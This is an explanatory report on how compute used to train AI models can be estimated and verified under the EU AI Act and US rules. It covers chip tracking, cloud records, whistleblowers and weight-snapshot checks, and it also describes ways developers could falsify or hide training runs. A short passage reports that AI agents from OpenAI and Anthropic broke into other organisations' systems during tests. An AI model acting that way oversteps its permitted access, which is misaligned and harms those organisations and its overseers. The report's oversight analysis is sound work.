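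For the hardware method, Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format. If utilisation was 40%, which is an assumption, the cluster's speed was

16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days, and the detailed total would take about 72. A verifier could compare these predictions with the dates in the cluster's logs. The operation count calculated from a run's length depends heavily on utilisation, because 67 days would give 1.9 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilisation and 5.7 × 10^25 at 60%. All these totals are above the EU threshold, so a verifier would not need the exact utilisation to classify Llama 3.1.

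### Who holds the records, and what they reveal

| | Hardware method | Model method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records needed | Number and type of chips, number format, duration, utilisation | Active weights, tokens and text lengths for each training phase |
| Who has them | The developer, and partly its cloud provider and chip vendor | Usually only the developer |
| Secrets exposed | Size and efficiency of the cluster | Model design and size of the training data |
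| Main difficulty | Separating jobs that share a chip | Knowing about every training phase |

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and exposes less sensitive information. They suggest accepting cluster-wide averages because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes and individual logs would be unwieldy. But a verifier that receives only averages cannot recalculate them, so the developer should at least keep the underlying logs.

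A cloud provider can confirm some of the inputs, because it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the customer's compute. But the limit covers only one provider, and a developer could split a run across several. Some developers also own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand a cloud provider's data. The study therefore suggests a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their declarations.

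Electricity use provides another check, and the Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 16,384 of them running for 67 days would use at most about 18 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. The power company has its own meter readings, although a reading for a whole building also includes electricity used by other computing jobs.

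### Declaring 60% of the threshold

In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite found differences of up to a factor of two, partly because some inputs were guesses. Honest developers can therefore get different totals for the same run.

Suppose a developer uses one method and declares 6 × 10^24 operations, 60% of the threshold. If the other method gives 1.4 times as much, the total is 8.4 × 10^24, still below the threshold. If it gives twice as much, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. A single estimate between 50% and 100% of the threshold therefore leaves it unclear whether the other method would put the run above it.

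The guidelines let developers choose either method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For a declared 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that margin gives a range of 4.2 × 10^24 to 7.8 × 10^24, so the developer appears to be below the 10^25 threshold. But if the other method gives 1.2 × 10^25 for the same run, its range starts at 8.4 × 10^24. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one of the estimates must be outside the permitted margin. A developer that uses only one method won't discover this, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose the method that gives the lower figure.

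The study recommends reporting both estimates and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here the mean is 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, although the higher estimate is above it. Averaging reduces random error but can hide an omission, so with a gap this large the verifier would do better to ask for the inputs and find the cause. If the second estimate were 7 × 10^24, even adding 30% for error would give only 9.1 × 10^24, and the verifier could reasonably accept the declaration.

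Deliberate falsification is harder to catch. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a training run on a cluster like Meta's, where the run would take about 21 days at 40% utilisation. The developer could report the true number of chips and dates, which its cloud provider would confirm, but claim a utilisation of 20%. That is still within the normal range, and it halves the total to 6 × 10^24. The developer could also halve the number of training tokens it reports so that the two methods agree.

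Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the methods cannot detect this kind of fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. They consider a gap of more than ten times implausible enough to be evidence of a violation, but this test would catch only very large discrepancies. Detailed utilisation logs would be more useful, and the developer would also have to explain why it ran an expensive cluster at half the usual speed. Neither method can detect undeclared runs, and checking what the chips computed requires other techniques.

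A regulator could also estimate compute from a model's test scores, since models trained with more compute usually perform better. But in one experiment the study cites, fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute. An unusually high score is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that a developer under-reported compute.

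### What counts towards the total

Developers also have to decide which work to count. The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that counts only work that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The table applies both rules to an imaginary developer whose main training run uses 60% of the threshold.

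| Work | Operations | Guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run | 6 × 10^24 | Count | Count |
| Generating reusable synthetic data, kept private | 2.5 × 10^24 | Count | Leave out |
| Reinforcement learning, including generating answers | 2 × 10^24 | Count | Count |
| Training a separate model to score the answers | 0.5 × 10^24 | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | 3 × 10^25 | Leave out | Leave out |
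| **Total** | | **1.05 × 10^25** | **8 × 10^24** |

The developer is above the threshold under the guidelines and below it under the study's rule, even though the model is the same.

Synthetic data is training material that AI models produce. If it is private, the guidelines count the compute used to generate it, including the rejected samples. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data can be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The developer in the table could therefore bring its total down to 8 × 10^24 by publishing its data, without changing the model, although its competitors could then use the data too. Under the study's rule, the developer would not even need to publish the data to bring its total down. The rule does treat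 data from inside and outside the company alike, which is an advantage because a buyer may have no way of knowing how much compute its supplier used.

Distillation means training a model to imitate another, usually larger, model (the parent). Neither rule counts the parent's training compute, which here was five times that of the smaller model's main run. If the parent goes on the EU market, it needs its own notification. If the parent stays inside the company, the smaller model may inherit much of its ability and still have a low declared total. The guidelines explicitly exclude the parent's training compute, although they treat all later development by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle, which might support counting it. The Commission can close this gap by designating a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is below the threshold.

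In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or actions, receives scores for them and learns from the scores. Producing the answers can take far more computation than learning from them. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation. The 6 × P × D formula also leaves out the computation used to generate answers unless the developer adds it separately.

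Under the study's proposal, developers could also leave minor techniques out of their detailed accounts if those techniques add up to less than 20% of the total compute. This would reduce paperwork, but it is risky near the threshold. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 operations and omit another 2 × 10^24, about 18% of the total, even though the sum exceeds 10^25. The guidelines' general rule has no such exemption.

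A developer that builds on its own older model has to add the new compute to the old, because the guidelines treat the two as one model. Under the guidelines, developers also count the compute used to produce any existing weights they combine or start from. For systems assembled from several trained models, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, though they acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, for example, would count as 10^25 instead of 10^26.

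A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that spent 3 × 10^24 operations on improving Llama 3.1 405B would be well below that level, although the resulting model would have taken over 4 × 10^25 operations in total. Companies that make small adjustments therefore avoid these duties, but Erben and colleagues point out that later training can add a lot of ability with little compute.

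These gaps matter most for mid-sized developers, because the largest runs are far above 10^25. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 so that regulators can focus on fewer models. Llama 3.1 would then be at about 40% of the threshold, and the uncertain cases would be developers declaring between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26.

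### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents and information, evaluate models, and require developers to reduce risks or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the developer.

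The power to request documents is the most useful one for checking compute. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation that includes the compute used, the training time and details of the model's design, which are most of the inputs to both formulas. An evaluation of the finished model would show what it can do, but would give only a rough idea of the compute used to train it.

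Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. The office also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help expose falsified compute figures, since an employee may know the real utilisation. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than thirty recipients and covered both safety and copyright.

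By October, attention had turned to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Nothing in these reports suggests that the office was checking a declared compute figure.

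Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the companies challenge this reading and win, the Commission could lose access to evidence about some of the most serious pre-release failures. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in mid-October that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

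On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the Commission always requests information first and could then open formal investigations.

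## Finding training runs that were not declared

A verifier can check a declared run against the logs of one cluster over a few weeks, but cannot use those logs to rule out a run elsewhere. To establish that the developer did no other training runs, the verifier has to know about every suitable chip the developer could have used anywhere, and roughly what each chip was doing for the whole period.

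A verifier can search for hidden data centres, or it can track chips from the factory and show that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer tracking chips, because few companies make advanced chips, a well-hidden data centre may be hard to spot, and several small sites can increasingly work together as one large one. They would also monitor data centres. With either method, the verifier needs evidence from people and companies outside the developer.

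### How much of a fleet the verifier must account for

An H100 running at 40% utilisation sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so some 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days. A site with 200,000 chips has 18 million chip-days over 90 days, so the run would use 16% of its capacity. A run of 10^25 operations would use only 1.6%.

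To rule out an undeclared run, the verifier has to account for enough chip time that what remains is too little for the run. At this site, the verifier has to account for more than 84% of all chip time to rule out a 10^26 run, and more than 98.4% to rule out a 10^25 run. The required share rises with the size of the fleet and the length of the period, because the same run becomes a smaller part of the total.

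| Fleet and period | Chip-days available | Share to account for (10^26 run) | Share to account for (10^25 run) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 chips, 90 days | 18 million | 84% | 98.4% |
| 200,000 chips, one year | 73 million | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 chips, 90 days | 90 million | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 chips, one year | 365 million | 99.2% | 99.92% |

The one-year rows matter because a developer in no hurry could hide a 10^26 run on about 8,000 chips. Assuming 40% utilisation also makes the verifier's task look easier than it is, because the verifier has to allow for an unusually efficient hidden run. At 60% utilisation, and with 8-bit numbers that double the chip's speed, the 10^26 run needs less than a million chip-days. The verifier would then have to account for about 95% of the 200,000-chip site's capacity over 90 days instead of 84%.

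Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier tests whether the entries are true, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. Testing is essential because a developer can overstate the chip-time a run used. For example, a declared 10^26 FLOP run at 20% utilisation would take 5.8 million chip-days. If the chips really ran at 40%, the register would still add up to 100%, but half of that time would be free for a second run of the same size.

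Some false entries are obviously implausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. It would be more plausible to claim that the compute was used to answer customers' requests, since every developer answers such requests and their volume changes from hour to hour.

### What a cloud provider can see

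Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have records of what they used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving these providers a role like that of banks under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would identify large customers, keep records, compare customers' declarations with actual use, and cut off customers that break the rules. A provider could also refuse to release a large block of chips until the customer proves it has notified the government of its training run.

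Providers' billing records identify the customer and show the most compute it could have used. Providers also have technical data, such as power draw and network traffic, that can help identify the type of work. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Answering users' questions takes much smaller groups of chips, and these groups exchange little data with one another.

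Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large-scale training from data of this kind, and can already estimate how many operations it used. But without seeing the customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what the model was trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. It could therefore catch an undeclared run on its own machines, but fail to notice that a customer had trained a model to break into computers while declaring it as a general assistant.

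The customer can make a training run harder to recognise by mixing it with other jobs, pausing it irregularly or reducing the traffic between chips. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will be difficult to classify jobs from outside measurements, such as power consumption, when the opponent is a well-resourced government. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could learn what known jobs look like on those machines. A customer might also admit to training but claim that it trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would need enough detail about the jobs to dispute this.

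Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks by the provider may be enough for less risky activities, while rules could require continuous monitoring for riskier ones. However, a provider has a commercial reason not to check too closely, because a customer that rents 32,000 chips brings in a lot of revenue.

### When the developer owns the data centre

The largest cloud companies also build advanced AI models or have close partnerships with companies that do. Google and Meta, for example, train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use as to a customer's. The company would then have to keep records, but the employee responsible for reporting an undeclared run would work for the same company as the people carrying it out.

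The verifier has to compile its own inventory of chips. The chip maker knows how many it delivered, and inspectors can count the chips in the racks and compare their identifiers with the declared list. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors also install cameras, which require no new technology, to check that the declared chips stay in place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a practice from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors check a building's design for hidden rooms.

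Google also designs its own AI chips, so Google itself holds some of the sales records. A verifier would have to get records from the factories that make those chips.

A complete chip inventory establishes the total in the accounting table, but the developer still writes the register of what the chips did. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name doctored logs and concealed hardware as the main ways to defeat a data centre inspection. Counting chips addresses concealed hardware, but the verifier also needs some way of checking the computation itself to detect doctored logs.

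### Runs split between providers or sites

A developer could rent 4,000 chips from each of eight cloud providers and have enough for a 10^26 run in about 90 days, while each provider would see one mid-sized customer. Heim and colleagues recommend that all providers keep records in the same form and that someone combine them. This would almost have to be a public authority, since the providers compete and cannot see each other's accounts. The authority would also need to know who owns each customer, because the developer could otherwise rent through eight subsidiaries. Wasil and colleagues mention a related trick, doing the work in an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer.

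Scher and Thiergart consider runs split across several data centres one of the main difficulties in verification. Large runs would normally take place in a few big data centres, but they expect that violators would respond to a limit on training by using many smaller ones, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Seven such sites would be enough for a 10^26 run in 90 days, if the slower connections between them did not slow the training. A single site would be enough for a 10^25 run. Inspectors who visit only the largest data centres would miss runs of either size at these smaller sites.

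Splitting a run across sites leaves evidence on the network, because the sites have to keep exchanging adjustments to the model's weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, one full set of adjustments at two bytes per weight is 810 gigabytes, while a written answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. A network operator can measure the volume even if it cannot read the encrypted content. However, researchers are developing training methods that exchange adjustments less often or compress them, which would make split runs harder to detect this way.

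Scher and Thiergart suggest physically restricting the connections between chips. For instance, groups of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but very slow links to everything else, fast enough to send out text answers but too slow for the adjustments made during training. Inspectors would need access to the building to enforce this, but they would not need to see any code.

### Sales records and the location of chips

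Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so counting the chips produced is easier than tracking their use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or the number of its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Customs officials could look for imports that far exceed the needs of the declared data centres in a region, and banks could flag unusually large purchases. A violator could respond by buying through shell companies, using older chips or making chips domestically.

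Sales records also go out of date as soon as someone resells the hardware. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent case in which Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, so the shipping record did not show that they had moved to Shanghai.

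A location check is meant to show where the chip is now. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai could not appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,750 kilometres away, because its reply to a server there would take at least 25 milliseconds, and the owner can't speed up a reply, only delay it. The weak point is the chip's private key, the secret number with which it signs. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location, since a computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign replies as the chip in Shanghai.

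The chip industry and its largest company, Nvidia, have reportedly given different accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

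Foster's account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The customer installs a program that reports on the chips. According to TechInformed, which cites Reuters, the software estimates the chips' location from this data and from the time the chips take to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

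The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, half the number at the site in the accounting example. Converge Digest reports that attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a signature, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the H100. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

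Location checks were designed to catch smuggling. They are less useful against a licensed developer, who can carry out an undeclared run on chips that are where they should be. The checks still provide a reliable count of the chips whose computing time the developer then has to explain.

### Electricity, heat and satellite images

A data centre for a 10^26 run would be hard to power in secret. Its 32,000 H100 chips, at 700 watts each, would draw about 22 megawatts before cooling. The 3,200 chips for a 10^25 run would draw about 2.2 megawatts, which is much easier to pass off as the demand of a factory or an ordinary data centre. Wasil and colleagues accept that estimates of compute from energy use are coarse and may reveal only large violations.

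Some of the necessary records already exist. Heim and colleagues note that EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance, a threshold both of these sites would far exceed. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials with both figures could ask an operator that declares 3,200 chips but draws 22 megawatts to explain the mismatch.

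A violator could avoid the public grid by putting the data centre inside a power plant, as Wasil and colleagues point out. At a known data centre, the developer does not need to hide the electricity use, because the meter does not show whether 16% of the power went to a secret training run or to serving customers.

Satellites can help find buildings that are missing from every register. Commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, including cooling equipment, and infrared images can reveal the heat that chips give off even when the building is disguised. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to decide where to send inspectors. But an operator can build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says underwater data centres would be hard to find. The study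 also recommends asking suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centres need besides chips.

These methods produce leads, which someone has to follow up on site. That is easier for a regulator dealing with a company under its own laws than for one government investigating another. Wasil and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice when non-compliance is suspected.

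### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a hidden run that leaves no unusual trace in any outside record. Employees can also say what a run was for and whether managers knew they had to declare it, which is the kind of evidence a prosecutor needs. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. The EU's AI Office already has a reporting channel.

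The American securities regulator has shown that paying whistleblowers can help. They are entitled to 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The company settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. An AI researcher with valuable shares in their employer may need an offer of that size to report it.

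A hidden run is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the sampling formula gives a 64% chance that at least one will. With 10 people, the chance is 18%. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent and the true chance could be considerably lower. A company could also tell most of the staff that a run was authorised, or prevent them from contacting the regulator. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which give employees a chance to speak without having to initiate contact.

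### How feasible the studies think it is

Heim and colleagues are the most optimistic of the three groups about using existing tools, but they write about cloud customers, so much of their evidence does not apply to developers with their own data centres. Wasil and colleagues think governments can detect large AI facilities with existing methods. These methods are much weaker against deliberate concealment or violations in software. Inspections would give better assurance. Wasil and colleagues regard tracking and reporting built into chips as promising but long-term.

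Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many international agreements very soon if necessary, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. Physical access can often replace missing technology. They also warn that the vast majority of their methods need years of development, and that it would be difficult to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Their analysis assumes that a sophisticated state is trying to evade verification. A company operating under a licence has fewer ways to hide a training run, and a regulator can make access to its buildings a condition of the licence.

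Wasil and colleagues hope that combining methods will cover the gaps in each. If three methods each miss half of all hidden runs, and their failures are independent, only one run in eight escapes all three. But some methods may share a weakness, and using two of these may catch few more runs than using one. For example, a data centre inside a power plant could escape both the grid operator's meter and an analyst looking for unexplained heat.

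### American rules in December 2026

Heim and colleagues (2024) described a plan under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule with a narrower aim took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent them in neighbouring countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the new rule is meant to prevent this.

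A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take 386 days to complete a 10^25 run, so any customer that could finish one within a year would exceed the limit.

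The rule also deals with runs split across data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres that share resources and work as one, and it applies if a data centre changes how it uses the chips after delivery. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

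BIS expects suppliers to do much of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS wants them to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A licensing law could use a similar presumption against a developer that will not explain how it used its chips.

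WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for this. The bureau previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. Even if the rule survives, whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an American developer could rent 32,000 chips for an undeclared run without triggering it.

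Chip location rules are close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the necessary congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but it would not count the chips in American data centres.

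The version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and listed "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects that a company that can predict an audit can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, because an operator could also bring borrowed chips into the building for the count and send them back the next day.

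## Checking what the chips computed, from weight snapshots to network taps

Even after an inspector has counted every chip in a data centre, the developer's register is the only record of what those chips did. Two designs would let a verifier check the register without reading the developer's code, data or weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips save snapshots of the weights of the models they train. A 2026 working draft would leave the chips unchanged and record the traffic on the cables that connect them to the outside world. In both designs, the verifier draws random samples and has part of the developer's computation rerun.

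### Cryptographic commitments

Both designs use cryptographic commitments, which let a developer keep a record secret but not change it later. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Suppose a developer sends the verifier the hash of its training data in March. The hash is only a string of digits, so the verifier does not yet have the data. If the verifier demands the data in September, the developer has to produce exactly the file it had in March, because any other file would give a different hash.

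If a developer writes a false log and commits to it the same day, the log will still pass every later comparison with the commitment. The evidence is therefore stronger if equipment that the developer doesn't control produces the hash, or if the developer has to commit before it knows what it will need to hide.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a slice of the weights and updates it at every step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, pauses the chip at random moments and copies the slice to storage that the developer controls. The moments are random because a developer that knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The firmware also computes a hash of the slice, and either keeps the hash in memory that no other program can write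 to or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

A slice contains millions or billions of numbers. Training reproduces them almost exactly if someone repeats it with the same starting weights, data and settings, and a different run is extremely unlikely to arrive at the same values. The snapshot is therefore a fingerprint of the run, although the verifier needs something to compare it with. The full check has six steps:

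1. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
2. The developer regularly reports the hashes of the snapshots and of the transcripts that explain them.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from a directory of all the chips the developer owns. An inspector visits them, or the developer sends them to a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial numbers, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
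4. The developer loads the matching transcripts into a small cluster of chips that both sides trust. The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, and it confirms that the transcripts match the hashes.
5. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the following checkpoint or with the snapshot.
6. If the results match, the cluster runs programs that test the transcript against the rules. They might add up the compute, search the data for computer attacks or measure the finished model's abilities. The verifier learns only whether the developer passed.

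Unlike the compute estimates under the EU rules, this check would test whether the developer carried out a run with the data and methods it declared. It would also expose an undeclared run on known chips, because a sampled chip would hold a snapshot that matches no accurate transcript of a declared run. The developer has to keep transcripts even for small runs, since a single slice does not show how large the run was.

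Shavit acknowledges a gap in the scheme. Researchers also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and firmware cannot easily detect training. Until someone solves this, the verifier has to exempt some chips, and its assurance covers only the chips the developer lets it monitor.

### How many chips to sample

One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to catch a run. Suppose the run uses c of the developer's C chips, and each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. The chance that a randomly chosen chip both took part and saved a snapshot within t days is

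q = (c / C) × (1 − e^(−f × t))

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day inspection period, so f × t is 3 and the second factor is 0.95. Nearly every chip in the run then carries evidence, and q goes into the usual sampling formula. The table gives his estimates of how many chips an inspector must sample per year to have a 90% chance of catching a year-long run.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips in the run | Samples if the developer owns 1,000 chips | If it owns 100,000 | If it owns 10 million |
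| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

On the same assumptions, 152 samples a year would be enough to catch a 10^26 run at the 200,000-chip site in the accounting example, and about 1,530 would catch a 10^25 run. Ruling out the larger run by accounting for chip time would mean explaining 96% of the site's capacity for the year. Shavit's figures are also cautious, because they are based on chips working at full speed, which reduces the number a run needs. At 40% utilisation, the 10^26 run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and 60 samples would be enough.

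Training on fewer chips for longer does little to help a developer avoid detection. Each inspection is less likely to sample a chip used in the run, but the run lasts through more inspections. Shavit calculates that even making the run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time does not help either, because the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

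The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A snapshot from the permitted part of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. To catch smaller violations, the verifier can use half the limit when calculating how many samples to take, which roughly doubles the number.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a 10^25 run within 30 days would take about 232,000 samples a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so 50 million chips would need about 1,160 inspectors. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites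 an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023.

### Forging a training record

A developer that broke the rules would try to produce a false transcript that ends at the true snapshot. Shavit's check builds on "proof of learning", a 2021 method for showing who trained a model. That method was meant to defeat an outsider who had only the finished weights and an unordered copy of the data, and other researchers soon found forgeries that passed it. A licensed developer is better placed to forge a transcript than that outsider because it has the true one. It may also be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

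Some forgeries relabel real weights. The developer could hide earlier training by claiming that a snapshot shows the random numbers a run started from. It could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Other forgeries use invented data, constructed so that repeating the training produces the weights in the snapshots.

Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it does not yet know what the snapshots will contain and so cannot prepare a false transcript that ends at one of them. Committing to the data in advance is hard in reinforcement learning, because much of it is generated during the run. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret,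 as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger has to guess what it will check.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In one of the paper's methods, the developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. Another method uses the fact that models temporarily do unusually well on examples they have just trained on. If the developer claims to have used certain examples shortly before a checkpoint, but the model at that checkpoint does not do unusually well on them, the developer probably used something else.

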